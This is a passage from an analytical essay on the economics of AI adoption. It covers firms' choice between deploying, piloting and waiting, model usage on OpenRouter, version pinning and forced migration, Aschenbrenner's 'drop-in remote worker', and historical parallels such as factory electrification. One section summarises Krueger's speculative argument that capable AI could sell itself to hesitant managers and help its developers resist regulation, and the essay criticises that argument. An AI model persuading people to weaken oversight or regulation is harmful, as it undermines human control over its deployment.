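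A deployed system earns A × k × m in each period, where m is the capability of the model, k is the firm's own skill at using AI, and A is the importance of the task. Deployment has a cost that the firm can't recover. A firm that deploys today, at capability m0, will work in the next period with a capability of

m0 + ρ(M − m0)

where ρ is the share of the improvement that its system captures without a second investment. The share is high in a modular system, in which engineers can replace the model and leave the rest alone. It is low if the software and the staff's routines depend on the quirks of the old model. A firm that waits can have the whole improvement later but earns nothing in the meantime. A pilot earns nothing either, but for a small fee it raises k.

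The table shows the value of each choice for some of Tewari's illustrative numbers, with today's capability set at 1.

| Expected capability of the next model | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

For a system that captures 20 percent of the improvement, faster expected progress turns immediate deployment from a loss into a small gain, but it adds far more to the value of a pilot, so the firm has less reason to deploy immediately. With these numbers, deployment is the best choice only if the system captures at least about 66 percent of the improvement when the expected capability is 1.4, 48 percent when it is 1.8, and 73 percent when it is 2.4. Moderately faster progress therefore makes deployment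 easier to justify, while very fast progress makes it harder.

Uncertainty about the next model also favours delay. A firm that has waited can decline a disappointing model and still profit from an unexpectedly good one. A wider range of outcomes with the same average therefore raises the value of waiting, but not the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average.

Tewari also calculates how capable AI must be before a firm commits, if the firm can choose when to do so. Uncertainty raises this threshold, while skill and modularity lower it. With Tewari's illustrative values, a firm with a fully modular system commits at about 41 percent of the capability that a firm with no modularity requires. This version of the model works only if the value of AI grows more slowly than the rate at which firms discount the future (Tewari sets the two at 2.5 and 10 percent a year). AI has probably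 improved much faster than that, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

The model weakens the premise that many organisations have already built what they need. Some firms that report using AI may have only a pilot. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues as evidence that firms do wait. It found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after ChatGPT's launch. But that finding concerns investment in general, so it is weak evidence of how many firms held back from integrating AI.

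At the same time, the model supports the premise that new AI models fit into the integrations firms already have. Firms with modular systems have the most reason to deploy early, so if firms choose sensibly, those that have already built integrations will tend to be those that can upgrade easily. But people probably built many early systems in a hurry, without considering how easy they would be to upgrade.

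Waiting can also lead to a jump in deployment. Firms that ran pilots have learned how to use AI, and a model that is clearly good enough would give them all a reason to commit at about the same time. Firms that did nothing can skip the weaker models and start with the best one. But both groups still have to pay for deployment and carry it out, which takes longer than changing a setting. They may also keep waiting because they expect the next model to be even better. Tewari's model can't represent this repeated choice because it has only two periods.

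### Three releases on OpenRouter

The best evidence on how fast customers adopt a new model comes from the model platform OpenRouter. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) recorded daily use of 249 models there from 11 January to 11 April 2025. Three important models came out during that period, and Fradkin compared the use of each with the use of models its users might have switched from.

| Release | Use of the new model | Use of comparable models |
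| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February | Rose quickly above every model in the comparison | No drop at the time of the release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Rose quickly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as 3.7 rose; others showed no obvious change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Rose quickly, but stayed below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash | No obvious change |

In each case, use jumped and then settled within a few weeks, though it could keep growing more slowly after that. This strongly supports the claim that customers can adopt a new model quickly when the connections are in place.

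Fradkin's evidence is weaker support for a jump in total use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took over work that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been doing, so the upgrade fitted the old integration but didn't obviously lead users to delegate more. The two Gemini models seem to have brought in additional work. Even so, Fradkin describes total use of the platform as growing steadily, from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion. That growth is very fast, but it shows no clear jump from any single release.

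Price may explain some of the additional work. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a cheap, fast model that didn't lead the capability tests, and the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter was free, with a limit on requests. Daily spending on the platform rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000, much less than the fivefold rise in tokens, so the average price per token roughly halved. Fradkin calculated spending at fixed April prices, which means the average fell because use shifted toward cheaper models. But Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relation between price and use in their later study of OpenRouter. A model that cost 10 percent less had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Expensive models also tend to be better, though, which could hide a real effect of price.

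Fradkin acknowledges that the method assumes nothing else changed demand around the time of a release, such as a large application starting to use OpenRouter. It also assumes that the release itself didn't bring customers to OpenRouter from elsewhere. If people who had been buying Gemini directly from Google moved to OpenRouter, their existing use would be wrongly counted as market growth. The data leave out ChatGPT and Cursor, a popular coding application, and most of the traffic comes from applications for programming or for conversation with fictional characters.

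OpenRouter is also an unusually easy test of whether customers can adopt a new model, because its customers have chosen a service whose main purpose is to let them call any model in the same way. An insurer that has a direct connection to one developer, a contract naming that developer and a legal review of the developer's data handling will probably take longer to change supplier, although it can still upgrade to the same supplier's next model.

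Applications on OpenRouter often use several models at once. In Fradkin's data, the coding applications Cline and Roo Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most and Gemini 2.5 Pro second, and also made substantial use of DeepSeek and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A firm that uses several models can try a new one on a few tasks without risking the rest. It can also keep the other tasks on its existing models, so a good new model may get only part of the work.

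### Customers who stay with an old model

Users don't simply switch to whichever model offers the most for the money. Fradkin notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained very popular at $3 per million tokens, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test (73 percent, against 60 percent for Claude without extended reasoning). Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, the coding applications may have worked better with it, or users may have preferred what they knew.

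Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the loyalty of early Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro users to what they call the Glass Slipper effect. Once a model fits a developer's problem, the developer builds software and data flows around it and has little reason to rebuild for later models. Among GPT-4o mini users, only those who started in July 2024, the month it launched, stayed in large numbers. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

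These findings partly support the infrastructure argument and partly weaken it. If a model makes a new task possible and people then build on it, an upgrade can lead to substantial new use within weeks. But if those people stay with that model, a better one released later can't deepen their use, even if it would fit easily into what they have built. The retention figures can't show how often this happens, because they count a move to a model's successor as a loss, and Fradkin's data suggest that such moves are common.

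Old versions also persist elsewhere. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of requests from the last quarter of 2025 to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models still received 32 percent of requests to the model families shown in the paper, compared with about 25 percent for the newer V3.2. Older Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba also stayed in use alongside their successors. Firms had probably already tested the old version for their own purposes and tuned their prompts (the instructions they send to the model) to suit it, but Li and colleagues warn that a snapshot can't prove this. Measuring how long customers delay upgrading would require data that follow the same customers through several releases.

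### Pinned versions and testing

Firms that have a model working well often pin it, meaning that they name one exact, dated version in each request so that the model doesn't change. The alternative is to use a general name that switches to a newer version whenever the developer releases one, such as the auto-updated aliases Google has offered for its Gemini models.

OpenAI warns that the same messages may work differently on two versions of GPT-4o released only a few months apart, and advises customers to pin a version and build tests for their own application. OpenAI's *Model optimization* adds that developers must keep measuring and adjusting their applications because behaviour changes between versions.

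Before switching models, a cautious engineer at the insurer would run both on a sample of past complaints and compare the replies. OpenAI tells customers to compare outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before they move live traffic. If the new model does well, the engineer might use a staged rollout, giving it one complaint in twenty, then half, then all of them, with a quick way to switch back to the old model if something goes wrong. For an ordinary application, testing and rollout take days or weeks, which is short enough for a jump in deployment within months. A bank or hospital that needs formal approval for each change may take much longer.

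How much work the upgrade needs depends on the application. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* distinguishes three outcomes:

- The engineer changes only the model's name. This suits applications that already run on GPT-5.4 with short, clear prompts and don't depend on strict output formats or on tools.
- The engineer changes the name and lightly rewrites the prompts, for instance because the new model's answers are too long or other software needs them in a fixed format.
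- The upgrade needs changes to the code, for instance because the application uses an interface that doesn't support what it needs from the new model.

Even a simple model replacement can break existing software. Anthropic describes its Claude Opus 5 model as a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8 at the same price, and an engineer can request it by changing one line, but Anthropic also lists two changes that can cause failures. First, Opus 5 reasons before it answers unless the customer turns this off, and the reasoning counts towards the limit on output length. If the insurer had set a tight limit to keep replies short, the model might use much of it on reasoning and stop in the middle of a letter. Second, Opus 5 rejects some combinations of settings that Opus 4.8 accepted, so those requests fail until someone corrects them.

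Customers who have skipped versions have more to change. Those moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 must also remove settings that control randomness, replace an old way of setting the amount of reasoning, and allow for a new tokenizer that can produce up to 35 percent more tokens from the same text. A good engineer can make these changes easily, but a firm that has lost track of where it uses AI may need some time to find every place that needs them.

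Better models also make upgrades easier. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains how customers can ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to move their project to the new models. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through OpenAI's Responses interface, so an application that calls tools through the older Chat Completions interface needs new code. If a coding agent can write that code and run the tests, each new generation should take less work to adopt than the last. But the legal department would still have to give its approval, and people would still have to decide what counts as a good reply.

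### Forced migration

A firm can't keep a pinned model forever unless it can run the model itself. Developers withdraw old models, which Anthropic does mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. Google also switches retired models off permanently. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for most generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. But it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

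The table shows how long some widely used versions last, according to the two companies' schedules in early December 2026.

| Model | Version from | Shutdown | Months in service | Months of notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 | 2 |
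| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 2 |

Retiring a model also affects other companies' customers. Make, a service for linking applications into automated routines without writing much code, warned its customers that any routine still using Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 after June 15, 2026 would fail until its owner chose another model (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*).

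*The Ship-and-Pin Trap* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that pinning therefore only postpones work. It estimates that the notice arrives after 12 to 15 months, and that the team then suddenly has to spend three sprints (short work periods, often two weeks each) dealing with every undocumented way its software depends on the old model. This is one engineer's estimate, but the dates in the table make the timing plausible.

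Forced migration gives the infrastructure argument some support, because it limits how long a firm can ignore better models and makes each upgrade larger. Customers who stayed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 until it was shut down skipped Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic recommended that they go straight to Sonnet 5.5. For these customers, several modest releases became one large upgrade, which is more likely to carry a task past its adoption threshold. Across the economy, these upgrades are spread out, because firms use different models and the shutdown dates fall throughout the year.

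But a team with a deadline mostly wants its software to keep working as before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 upgrade procedure for coding agents is to make small changes that preserve behaviour, and to leave alone any use of an older model that the team may have pinned on purpose. An insurer that follows this procedure will have a much better model writing the same drafts for the same employees, who still check them, so the depth of deployment and the model's autonomy will not change.

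### Instructions written for a weaker model

Parts of the old integration can even hold a stronger model back. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, older prompts often prescribe every step because earlier models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 the extra detail can narrow the search for a solution or make the answers mechanical. The guide therefore advises customers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family, not a drop-in replacement, and to start again from the shortest prompt that does the job. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* had already recommended a light rewrite where the old prompt compensated for a weaker model's failure to follow instructions.

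Other developers' models show similar problems. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without being asked, and instructions to double-check make it check too much, so Anthropic tells customers to delete them. GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it can read. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting instructions can make it pause before the work is done, and strongly recommends that customers review those files. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may stop to ask about a contradictory rule that a weaker model might have ignored.

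None of these documents measures how much an unrevised prompt lowers output quality. Developers also have an interest in persuading customers that upgrading is easy and that disappointing results come from old prompts. Still, their advice suggests that an upgrade may help less on the first day than after a few weeks of revising prompts, and that a quick trial with the old prompts could lead a firm to underestimate the new model.

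Some parts of an old integration remain useful after a model upgrade, while others may become a hindrance. At the insurer, the connection to the customer database is useful with any model, as are the record of past complaints, the contract with the supplier, and the staff's knowledge of what a good reply looks like. The step-by-step prompt and the rule that a person reads every reply both compensate for a weak model. With a stronger model, the prompt may be harmful, and the rule may cost more than it saves once errors are rare.

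How much of a firm's work the integration reaches matters even more. The insurer connected the model to complaints and gave it permission to write drafts. Settling claims would require access to policies, medical reports and the payment system, which nobody arranged because the old model couldn't have done the work. A firm's integration therefore tends to match the abilities of the model it was built for. In the example of the 60 percent of firms, suppose their connections reach only 10 percent of the suitable tasks. Use could then double at once, from 3 to 6 percent of all tasks, but the rest of the rise to 24 percent would require new connections. A coding agent that already has access to a firm's whole codebase could take on much more new work.

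### Noticing and allowing

These sources provide the least evidence for the last premise, that managers notice the improvement and act on it. At the insurer, the engineer who changes the model sees the test results, the employees see that they correct fewer drafts, and a manager decides whether to stop the checks. Each has only part of the information. If the employees think that fewer checks would put their jobs at risk, they have little reason to tell the manager how good the drafts have become. The manager also takes the blame if an unchecked reply goes wrong, while the firm gets most of the savings.

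A programmer who uses a coding agent is in a much better position, because the same person tries the new model, sees whether the code works, and decides how much to hand over next time, often without asking anyone. The infrastructure argument is strongest for this kind of user, who already has broad access and personal discretion. It is weaker where, even after a model produces better drafts, an organization must grant new permissions and then redesign the whole process. A model that could use the same screens and accounts as an employee would need fewer connections built in advance, but someone would still have to give it an account.

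## The argument from AI that needs little integration

An AI system that could work through an employee's screens and accounts might spread quickly even among firms that had never built anything for AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave an early and clear version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He describes a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new hire would. It reads the company's documents, messages colleagues, uses their software, and can work alone on a large project for the equivalent of weeks.

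The models between GPT-4 and that agent would be much harder to use, because firms would have to change their working practices and build infrastructure around them. Aschenbrenner thinks this tedious work could plausibly take longer than the research leading to the drop-in worker. If so, firms would still be getting only part of the value of the intermediate models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic value of AI would jump. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect, and he is tentative about it. He expects the effect in the web version of the chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, but in the PDF he writes only that it "might" occur. He calls the jump "somewhat discontinuous" in both versions.

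The argument has four premises, the last of which Aschenbrenner mostly takes for granted:

1. Intermediate models take so much work to integrate that firms use only a small part of what they could do.
2. A drop-in worker needs little of that work.
3. It arrives before firms have finished integrating the intermediate models.
4. Employers are willing to give it the work of a remote employee.

Suppose that intermediate models could do 30 percent of all remote work if every firm fully integrated them, but firms have achieved only a tenth of that, so AI does 3 percent. Then a drop-in worker arrives that can do 50 percent, and employers that account for half of all remote work adopt it within six months. AI's share rises from 3 to 26.5 percent. If firms had already fully integrated the intermediate models, it would rise only from 30 to 40 percent. Slow integration therefore makes this jump larger,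 whereas it makes the jump from existing infrastructure smaller.

### The cost of setting up each task

The insurer pays for integration largely once for each kind of task. If a connection costs 50,000 to build and saves 20 per case, it pays for itself within a year only if there are at least 2,500 cases. If setup costs 1,000, 50 cases are enough. Complaints might reach 2,500 a year, while claims for damaged houseboats might reach only 50. If much office work consists of small, irregular tasks, cheaper setup could move more work to AI than better results on common tasks would.

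In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. He thinks human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks without special training processes.

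Cheaper setup causes a jump only if the cost falls in one step. If each release halved the cost, it would take six releases to fall from 50,000 to below 1,000, and more kinds of task would become worthwhile with each one. Aschenbrenner expects larger steps from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He cites tests that METR, an organisation that evaluates models, ran on systems built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model alone completed 5 percent of a set of agent tasks, and the version OpenAI released completed 20 percent. Better training, tools and agent software later raised this to nearly 40 percent.

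The drop-in worker requires three more gains of this kind. The model has to use a computer as a person would, absorb a company's context as a new employee does in the first month, and think for much longer. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently.

These abilities depend on each other like the steps in O-ring production. An agent that can reason for a week but can't open the company's files isn't much use as an employee. The last ability to arrive could therefore suddenly make the other two valuable. Aschenbrenner thought the underlying model might not need to be much better than GPT-4 for this to happen. But each ability can improve gradually. A model that can use a computer reliably for ten minutes already makes some custom connections unnecessary,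 and one that can do so for an hour eliminates more.

### Whether both arguments can be right

| | Infrastructure already built | AI that needs little integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What firms did beforehand | Connected an earlier model to their systems | Little or nothing |
| What the new model offers | Better work through the old connections | Work without special connections |
| Effect of slow integration so far | A smaller jump | A larger jump |
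| Where use should grow most | Firms that already use AI heavily | Firms that use AI little |

Both arguments can apply to the same insurer. A better model could take over more of the complaints work through the existing connection. Claims have no such connection, so automating them would require an agent that can open the insurer's systems as an employee does. One release could bring both changes. Both require better judgement, but the second also requires reliable use of a computer, so the first will probably come earlier for most firms.

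However, expecting a drop-in worker weakens the argument from existing infrastructure. A manager who expects one next year has a good reason not to pay for connections this year, as in Tewari's model of waiting. If many managers wait, fewer firms will have infrastructure for the next upgrade to use, and the jump will be larger if the drop-in worker does arrive. If it doesn't, the firms that waited will have lost time they could have spent on integration.

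The last row of the table gives an imperfect way to tell the arguments apart using data on firms. A drop-in worker would also benefit from earlier integration work, because it could use the written procedures and well-organised records left by that work. The heaviest users of AI might therefore gain most even if the new system needs no special connections.

### AI that deploys itself

*The real AI deploys itself* (Krueger, 2025) makes the stronger claim that "real AI", meaning AI at least as good as top human scientists, could supply the expert labour needed to deploy it. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, accepts that today's AI faces the usual obstacles: firms must learn how to integrate it, leaders are slow to trust it, regulation delays it, and it may need experience of the real world. But he argues that enough expert labour can already remove much of this friction, and that such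 experts are scarce.

In Krueger's account, AI companies could offer free AI consultants to plan the integration and a free one-month trial of an AI workforce. The AI would learn a job by shadowing employees and talking to them. It would also sell itself to hesitant managers, who would face pressure once their competitors adopted it, and help its developers resist regulation. Krueger compares this to Uber, which broke laws as it expanded but won over so many customers that opposing it became a losing political move. The companies' ordinary desire for profit would be enough to drive all this, even if no AI escaped human control.

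The labour part of this argument is convincing. A comment on the 2024 essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* argues that integrating a technology takes a certain number of engineering hours, and that if AI can provide them, integration takes less time. As a small example, OpenAI's coding agent can already move a customer's software to a newer model.

But only part of the delay is engineering. Suppose that connecting AI to claims takes the insurer eight months of engineering and then four months of approvals. If AI does the engineering 20 times faster, the total falls from 12 months to 4.4, and the approvals keep it from falling below four. A delay of about four months is still short enough for a regime change if most firms start at about the same time. If they start at different points over three years, use will take about three years to rise.

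Krueger's case that AI would shorten the approvals too relies on its ability to persuade. This is the more speculative part, because unions, rivals and regulators could use the same AI to argue for delay. Krueger acknowledges that people can add obstacles as well as remove them, and that mistrust and regulation could slow adoption, but expects this resistance to be too weak unless society acts before such AI exists. The argument also sets a demanding definition of real AI, as a system as good as the best human experts. It describes what might follow from such a system, but gives no reason to think that any particular upgrade will produce one. Sarma and colleagues think this disagreement may be hard to settle bit by bit. People may have to see how systems that are far more capable deal with the obstacles.

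Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, reject the idea of a capability threshold that sets off mass layoffs. They divide knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI speeds up the executing. Willison (2026) quotes their finding that the remaining bottlenecks in software include deciding what to build, checking the result and being accountable for it. They had already argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI needs many complementary innovations before it brings economic benefits, and that these spread only as fast as people and institutions adapt. Krueger would reply that a sufficiently capable AI could make many of those innovations itself. That seems right for new software and perhaps for deciding what to build, but being accountable isn't a skill a model can learn.

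### Missing capability or slow diffusion

Patel draws a different conclusion from the same comparison with human workers. In December 2025 he called slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. He argues that if models were really like human employees, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people. An AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what its other copies had learned. Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky because it is hard to tell who is good. With AI, they could copy a model they had already vetted.

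Patel's main evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the income of AI companies four orders of magnitude lower. The gap is huge, but it doesn't directly measure how much work AI can do. If an agent that costs $5,000 a year does the work of an employee who earns $50,000, AI revenue rises by only a tenth of the wage. Revenue also can't show whether the remaining gap exists because models are weak or because customers are slow to adopt them, which is the point in dispute.

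Patel thinks models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, as a person does. He has asked models to find the best clips in a transcript, and says they might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't coach them as he would an employee, so he still hires people. He expected AI companies to release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and to need another five to ten years to reach the human level. In his view, each improvement would spread quickly, but no single upgrade would bring the whole change.

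In February 2026 Patel put his claim to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei replied that diffusion is real and is "extremely fast, but not instant". He described the growth in what models can do as one fast exponential, followed by a second as they spread through the economy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can start using with very little setup. He said large firms were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology, with some shortening their purchasing procedures, but start-ups had adopted it many months earlier. A large firm has to involve its lawyers, pass security and compliance checks, and give everyone access. Its leaders have to understand why they should spend perhaps $50 million, and explain to managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using the product.

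This comparison is good evidence against the strong form of Patel's claim. Start-ups and large firms can buy the same agent, so a difference in model ability can't explain why large firms adopt it months later. The model may do worse on a large firm's old and complicated code, which would be a missing capability, but the legal and security steps would take time anyway. Amodei sells the product and so has a reason to blame customers for delays, but he concedes part of Patel's point. He named unreliable computer use as one obstacle to deployment, and said that the "country of geniuses in a data center" he expects did not exist yet.

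Revenue can also grow very fast without a break in the trend. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. That rate is about 21 percent a month, or 78 percent a quarter, so a 78 percent rise in the three months after a new model's release would only continue the trend. Amodei expects even very powerful AI to bring growth of perhaps three to ten times a year, which he calls a soft takeoff.

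### How far the comparison with hiring goes

Patel borrows part of his argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. A commenter on the 2024 essay about technology transitions doubted that most immigrants do. Someone who arrives in a new country may find odd jobs within weeks, but few people soon run an important trading desk at a bank. The drop-in worker might likewise get simple work long before work involving large sums or sensitive records.

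Of the integration needs, local knowledge is the one a more capable model can do most to remove. A model reads faster than any new employee, and if it keeps good notes, it can share them with every copy in the firm. Amodei says that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain about Claude's lack of experience at the company, because Claude learns from the code much of what a person would learn over months. Patel answers that few other jobs have such a complete written record. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* explains why experienced workers can't simply write down what they know. They often don't notice which background facts they rely on, and explaining why each one matters and how it connects to the others would take far too many words. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn unusual cases inside real organisations, and that this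 limits its speed. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks whether a model could instead carry over what it had learned elsewhere, which would leave each firm with less to teach it.

A more capable model can remove some of the need for supervision, but not all of it. A worker who makes fewer errors needs fewer checks, but a manager first needs evidence that errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a worker fails less than 5 percent of the time, the insurer needs 59 cases in a row without a failure. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000. A new employee who handles 20 complaints a day would take three days to complete 59 cases and 150 working days to complete 3,000. A model can work through 3,000 old complaints very quickly, but someone still has to judge its answers, and the test can't show how it will handle a new kind of fraud. Every copy of the model would also share any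 flaw, while the mistakes of 100 employees are more varied.

Access is harder because someone must decide which records an agent may see and which payments it may make. Firms already have routines for granting these rights to people, usually by role, and can extend those routines to agents. A more capable agent may earn more trust, but it can also do more damage with the same access, especially when many copies run at once, so firms won't necessarily give it more access.

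People or companies remain responsible for mistakes however capable the model is. An employer already answers for much of what its employees do, but it can also discipline them, and some professionals can lose their licence. An AI supplier could accept part of the liability in a contract, which would change who pays without improving the model.

The comparison with hiring works best for tasks that firms already give to outsiders. Another commenter on the 2024 essay, who runs the website Gwern.net, had been asking artists about decorative initial letters, which could have cost thousands of dollars and taken months of discussion. When image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for artists that night. The upgrade replaced human work almost at once because he could judge each picture at a glance, a bad one did no harm, and the generator needed no access to anything. Freelance work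 often comes as a separate project with a clear result, so a sonic boom might appear there first. Most employees' work is more closely tied to their colleagues' work.

### The forecast and the agents of late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected something like an agent co-worker by 2027, so his deadline hasn't passed. An early critique, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), objected that unhobbling would not stop models from reasoning poorly and inventing facts. Its evidence included GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with long numbers, which later models have largely overcome. Kannegieter's point that people never record most of their expertise has held up better.

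Agents have made the most progress on long tasks. They now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, though the 2024 description was of tasks that take weeks. Computer use has also improved quickly. In his February interview, Amodei recalled that models scored perhaps 15 percent on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary software, when Anthropic first released computer use, and 65 to 70 percent after 15 months. Still, an employee who failed a third of such tasks would need constant help. Agents have improved since then, but the best public model fails more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real paid freelance work.

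Absorbing a company's context is the least complete of the three abilities. Agents can read large collections of documents, but customers still write instruction files for them, and GPT-6 Astra may stop early if those files conflict. The agents also need accounts, permissions and someone to decide what they should do. Setup is therefore easiest for programmers, whose files are already on the computer and whose tests can catch many mistakes.

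So far, AI has moved towards a drop-in worker through a series of partly autonomous agents, each needing somewhat less setup than the last. Firms can start using each agent as it arrives, which weakens the case for one large jump in deployment. A later jump is still possible, because many firms have integrated very little AI and a fully reliable agent would be new to them.

Working alongside agents also doesn't necessarily reduce the need for people. The small media and software company Every reported in 2026 that a message in its internal chat was about as likely to reach an agent as a human. Yet it said there seemed to be more human work than ever. It had grown from four people to about 30 since the days of GPT-3 and was still hiring. The company isn't typical, since it is growing and very enthusiastic about AI, and it might have hired even more people without the agents. But its agents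 had already joined the company chat, as Aschenbrenner imagined, and had not taken over all the work its employees could do remotely.

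## What slows adoption after a better model arrives

A new model can reach every customer on the day of its release, but a year later most may still be using it much as they used the old one. Some of the delay is deliberate, because firms expect an even better model soon. The rest comes from the other investments a firm must make to use the model, the slow pace of institutions, the need to check work and take responsibility for mistakes, and the limited supply of computing power. A better model reduces only some of these obstacles, and it can worsen a shortage of computing power by increasing demand.

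### Factory electrification

The standard example of slow investment is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of factories' capacity for driving machinery (David 1990). Their share reached 25 percent in 1909 (Devine 1983), just over 50 percent in 1919 (David and Wright 2003) and about 78 percent in 1929 (Devine 1983). From 1899 to 1929 the log-odds of the share rose by about 0.14 a year, roughly a seventh of the slope for hybrid corn in Iowa.

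In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained little, because power was a small part of their costs. Devine puts fuel at between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of a product. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Even at the top of both ranges, the fuel saving alone was only 0.75 percent of the cost of a product.

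The large gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, put up lighter buildings, and change one department without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker, who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901, found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Satisfied owners may have been the most likely to report, but *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which studies North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also found that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

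Rearranging a factory often meant rebuilding it, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked. David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Power from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–17, and *Gains from factory electrification* links the delays to power transmission and finance. In the 1920s, when investment was high, many firms built new factories around electric motors. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright attribute part of this increase to higher wages and changes in the labour market.

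Productivity growth jumped even though electric motors spread steadily, with their share rising by between 20 and 30 percentage points in each of the three decades from 1899. AI's effects on the economy could likewise change abruptly long after the upgrade that made them possible, without any jump in deployment.

The insurer's complaints department resembles a factory that has installed a new motor but kept the old shafts. If drafting accounts for a fifth of the cost of handling a complaint, a model that halves the drafting cost saves 10 percent, and one that eliminates it saves only 20 percent. To save more, the insurer would have to change the process, perhaps by settling simple complaints in the first reply. A better model can help with this change more than a better motor could help reorganize a factory, because the model can also look up the policy and propose a settlement. But someone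 still has to redesign the department, and the old process still works.

### Co-invention

Large computer users had a similar experience when moving from mainframes, the large central computers behind payrolls and cash machines, to networks of personal computers and smaller servers. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) studies this move, and uses the term co-invention for the experiments and discoveries through which users make a technology more valuable. By the late 1980s the new systems worked as prototypes, and technologists expected a fairly quick change. Mainframe makers' sales and profits fell sharply. Large organisations began installing many more servers in the early 1990s, once networks let small machines work together, but most kept their mainframes. Total mainframe capacity at their data centres continued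 to grow, though more slowly.

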